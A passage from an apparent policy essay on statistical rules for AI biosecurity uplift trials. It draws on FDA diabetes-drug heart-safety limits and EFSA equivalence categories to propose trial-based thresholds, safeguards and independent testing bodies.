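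Amazon also required the plans' estimated chance of success to exceed a benchmark from past plots. For delivering a weapon, the benchmark was 55% for chemical plots but 7% for radiological ones, because past radiological plotters had usually failed. The radiological plans scored 23%, which was above their own benchmark but below the chemical one and the biological one of 26%. Experts' estimates for plans that nobody carried out are also hard to compare with the record of real plots.

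### How joint conditions cause misses

A regulator who requires two comparisons to pass will raise fewer false alarms but miss more real uplift. If two independent tests each have 80% power, both will detect real uplift only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time, so the rule would miss more than a third of the models that really give both kinds of uplift.

A rule that either test can satisfy has the opposite weakness. It raises the chance of a false positive from 5% to about 10%, according to an FDA warning reproduced in RAPS's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials*.

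| Rule | False positives if the model makes no difference | Power if both effects are real |
|---|---|---|
| One test | 5% | 80% |
| Both of two independent tests | 0.25% | 64% |
| Either of two independent tests | About 10% | 96% |

If two independent tests must both succeed, each needs about 89% power for the pair to have 80% power, which takes roughly 30% more people than giving each test 80% power. Amazon's two comparisons are not independent, because both use the crossover group's first-day plans. If each had 80% power, the chance that both succeeded could be from 60% to 80%. Gupta and colleagues do not report the power of either comparison.

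Even a larger trial would miss some real uplift. Amazon compares the observed increase with a 10% margin, so if the true increase is exactly 10% of the scale, the observed increase will fall below the margin by chance about half the time. Two independent comparisons would both reach the margin only about a quarter of the time. A regulator who wants to catch a 10% increase reliably has to set the threshold below 10%.

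Misses matter even more in a retest. Amazon trained the model to resist the radiological requests, updated its content filters and tested it again, then reported that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. If the retest had 64% power, an unchanged model would have had a 36% chance of the same result. A rule with a strict test for starting safeguards should therefore use a different test for ending them, such as whether the upper end of the interval is below the margin.

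### The FDA's limits for diabetes drugs

The FDA once used a test of that kind for new drugs. In 2007 researchers combined about 40 small trials and linked the diabetes drug rosiglitazone to a 43% higher risk of heart attack, and critics accused the agency of failing to protect patients. FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008) responded with limits on the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio of heart attacks, strokes and similar events:

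- If the upper end was 1.8 or higher, the company needed more evidence before it applied for approval.
- If it was between 1.3 and 1.8, the FDA could approve the drug but would generally require another trial to bring it below 1.3.
- If it was below 1.3, the company generally needed no further trial of heart risk.

Approval still depended on the drug's benefits outweighing its risks. The FDA also warned that an estimate of 1.5 would not be reassuring even if the upper end was below 1.8. It wanted an independent committee to judge the events without knowing who had taken the drug, and it allowed companies to combine trials under a plan written in advance.

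The guidance was not legally binding and did not require a dedicated trial for every drug. But *More Than 7 Years of Hindsight* (Regier, Venkat and Close, 2016) found that every novel diabetes drug approved since 2008 had gone through one, typically with 5,000 to 15,000 people. The FDA (2018) compared the evidence for three drugs. Their original trials recorded between 18 and 40 heart-related events each, while the later ones recorded between 621 and 1,302.

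A numerical limit lets a company calculate how much evidence it needs. One trial of semaglutide aimed to exclude a ratio of 1.8 and was to continue until at least 122 events had occurred. *A randomized, placebo-controlled study of the cardiovascular safety* of omarigliptin needed 632 events for 90% power to exclude a ratio of 1.3. By the same method, excluding a doubling of novices' success would take nearly 90 successes across both groups. A legal rule could require that many successes before a developer could cite a trial as proof that its model is safe.

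Active Site's laboratory trial had nine successes, and the upper end of its main interval was 2.62, so it would have failed even the looser limit of 1.8. Its cell culture result, with an upper end of 1.62, would have fallen in the range where another trial is needed. The FDA's limits can't simply be reused for uplift, because the agency chose them for common diseases and weighed them against a drug's benefits to the same patients.

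Healio (2018) reports that a large cardiovascular trial could cost more than $500 million. *Evaluating the cardiovascular safety of new medications for type 2 diabetes* counts 17 completed or ongoing trials with more than 140,000 participants. Robert Ratner of the American Diabetes Association told Regier and colleagues that the costs were "just enormous" for what researchers had learned about heart disease. Steven Nissen, a cardiologist who helped design the policy, promised to fight anyone who tried to reverse it.

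By 2018 eight drugs had completed such trials. None had raised the risk of the main heart events, and some had lowered it. When the FDA asked its advisers whether every new drug should still have to exclude an unacceptable risk, they voted 10 to 9 in favor, according to AJMC's *Narrow Vote Calls for Keeping Drug Safety Trials but Many See Changes*. The agency withdrew the guidance anyway. Its draft replacement, *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020), asked instead for minimum numbers of patients, including 1,500 who had taken the drug for at least a year. The FDA (2020) said in a press release that it would no longer require every company to rule out a specific degree of risk. Under the draft, the agency can still require that when early data raise a particular concern.

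The interval limits had answered the FDA's question, but after so many reassuring results, a uniform rule seemed wasteful. AI regulators are less likely to reach that conclusion, because each new model will probably be more capable than the ones already tested.

### Three rules applied to the same results

Suppose the margin is a doubling of the success rate and each trial reports a 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio. A legislature could write the rule in three ways:

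- Prove uplift: the regulator may restrict the model only if the whole interval is above 2.
- Prove absence: the regulator restricts the model unless the whole interval is below 2.
- Middle zone: an interval that includes 2 triggers temporary safeguards and a larger trial.

The table applies each rule to four results. The interval for written problems is a rough conversion from the odds ratio that Zhang and colleagues reported.

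| Result | Interval | Prove uplift | Prove absence | Middle zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices on written biology problems | About 2.4 to 5.3 | Restrict | Restrict | Restrict |
| Active Site, core tasks | 0.24 to 2.62 | No action | Restrict | Temporary safeguards, larger trial |
| Active Site, cell culture | 0.97 to 1.62 | No action | No action | No action |
| Los Alamos pilot, first attempt | About 0.45 to 20 | No action | Restrict | Temporary safeguards, larger trial |

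The rules give different results only when the interval includes 2, but small trials of hard tasks usually produce such intervals. In a trial with Active Site's group sizes and its success rate on the core tasks, about four in five models that made no difference would produce an interval that includes 2. After such a trial, a rule that requires proof of uplift would leave almost every model unrestricted, while a rule that requires proof of its absence would restrict most of the harmless ones.

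The rule also has to name the endpoint, because a developer that could choose between written problems and cell culture could choose the verdict.

When the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) compares a genetically modified crop with conventional ones, it sorts the result into one of four categories. Two are for clear results, and the other two, for inconclusive results, are "equivalence more likely than not" and "non-equivalence more likely than not". An inconclusive result goes in the first of these if the estimate itself lies inside the equivalence limits, and in the second otherwise. The opinion that set out this approach, EFSA (2009), also proposed when further evaluation should follow.

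An AI regulator could borrow the idea and use a trial's estimate to choose safeguards while a larger trial runs. Active Site's estimate for the core tasks was 0.79, below the threshold of 2, so light monitoring might be enough. The Los Alamos estimate was 3, which might justify stronger filters even though that trial had only ten people.

A middle zone with temporary safeguards needs a deadline, because the safeguards could otherwise last indefinitely, and a rule for what happens when the deadline passes. If the safeguards lapse automatically, a developer gains by delaying the larger trial. If they continue until the developer produces better evidence, the regulator has little reason to help produce it. Putting an independent body in charge of the trial reduces both problems.

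A complete rule might read as follows, with numbers that a legislature could change:

- An independent body compares people who have the model and the internet with people who have only an internet without AI tools.
- The participants are science graduates with training in using AI, and the endpoint is completion of a registered set of laboratory tasks.
- The trial has at least 90% power to exclude a doubling if the model makes no difference.
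- If the whole 95% interval for the risk ratio is below 2, the developer may remove its extra safeguards. If the whole interval is above 2, the regulator may restrict the model further.
- If the interval includes 2, the safeguards stay for a year while the body runs a larger trial. If that trial is also inconclusive, they continue, but the regulator may not withdraw the model on that evidence alone.

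### Combining and repeating trials

Combining trials is one way to get a larger sample. Four trials as imprecise as Active Site's, each with a risk ratio of 0.79, would together give an interval from about 0.43 to 1.44, which excludes a doubling. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, so four at that price would cost $7.6 million.

That calculation assumes that the trials measure the same effect. Suppose that four successive models multiply novices' success by 1, 1.3, 1.7 and 2.2. Their geometric mean, which researchers use to average ratios, is about 1.5. Pooling the trials could correctly put the average below 2 even if the only model still on sale was the fourth, which is above 2.

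Even similar products can give different results. In its 2018 review, the FDA noted that one drug in a class had reduced heart risk while two others had made no difference. It could not tell whether the drugs, the trial designs or chance explained this. A rule could allow pooling trial results across copies or minor updates of one model, but require a separate estimate for each major release.

Repeated trials also give a developer more chances to pass by luck. If a model exactly doubles success, the upper end of a 95% interval will fall below 2 in about one trial in 40. A developer that ran ten trials and published only the best would pass about 22% of the time. The remedy is to register every trial before it starts and count them all.

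A regulator who tests the data as they come in faces a similar problem. Testing the accumulating results five times at the 5% level raises the chance of at least one false positive to about 14%. Medical researchers avoid this by setting a stricter level for the early tests, and a legal rule should require the same.

### Who runs the trial, and which model it covers

A developer that runs its own trial chooses the task, the sample size and when to stop, and it benefits from a null result. METR's account of the Active Site trial suggests that AI companies could jointly fund trials, or that government AI safety institutes could run them. Most of the cost is fixed, so adding another company's model to a shared trial could be fairly cheap.

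Cost is a weak reason for a large developer to object to a trial requirement, because the price of one large heart trial would pay for more than 260 trials like Active Site's. METR describes a shortage of skilled staff, which is another reason to have a few permanent trial bodies rather than a new team at every company.

A permanent body could also reuse its control data. If earlier trials had established how often people succeed with only the internet, ruling out a doubling on Active Site's core tasks would take about 180 new participants instead of 730. But that success rate may become outdated as search tools improve and people get better at using them, so the body would still need some new control participants in each round.

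Trials are hard to speed up, even with more money. Hong and colleagues gave participants new models as they came out during the trial, so their result describes a changing set of models rather than any single one. This was a sensible way to keep the trial current, but a trial under a law that applies to a named model would need separate groups for the old and new versions.

METR raises the possibility of a continuous trial that would recruit new people as new models appear. That would shorten the wait but not end it, because participants would still need weeks to do the laboratory work.

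A rule therefore has to state how long a result lasts. One option is to let a null result cover successor models until one beats the tested model by a set amount on quick written tests. The null result would then lapse, and the safeguards would return until a new trial produced results. A finding of uplift would apply to every successor unless the developer showed that its new safeguards had removed the uplift. The body would also need to check the quick tests against laboratory results from time to time.

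### Rare, skilled attackers

Trial volunteers are not the people lawmakers fear most. If one person in a thousand had the skill and persistence to cause a catastrophe with a model's help, a group of 77 volunteers using the model would have about a 7% chance of including at least one such person.

Amazon's study deliberately excluded skilled people. Gupta and colleagues argue that experts could already plan an attack, and that including them would inflate the measured uplift. A control group with the same training would prevent that, because existing skill would raise both groups' scores. Their better reason is that most company policies concern whether a model makes novices dangerous.

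Regulators who also worry about skilled attackers could start by changing who takes part in trials. The FDA told companies to include patients at high risk of heart disease, partly so that trials would record enough events. An uplift trial could likewise recruit biology graduates who use AI well, and report the best results as well as the average. METR warns that trials with teams of experts will be much harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success at novel research is harder to define.

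Where no trial is practical, a rule could rely on what the model can do by itself. If specialists can get it to solve problems that normally stop a skilled attacker, they have shown without a control group that the help exists. Such a rule is a reasonable trigger for safeguards that cost little, but a poor basis for a ban, because it doesn't measure how much the help adds. It would also cover nearly every leading model, since OpenAI's o3 had already outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in early 2025.

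A rule could instead set a standard for the safeguards. Testers can attack a filter hundreds of times in a week, far faster than novices can learn laboratory work. As with novices, no successes in about 300 attempts would put the upper limit on the success rate at 1%. But a skilled attacker looks for the one method the testers missed, and may share it once it works. So the developer would have to keep testing after release, watch for signs of misuse and report the attacks that succeeded.
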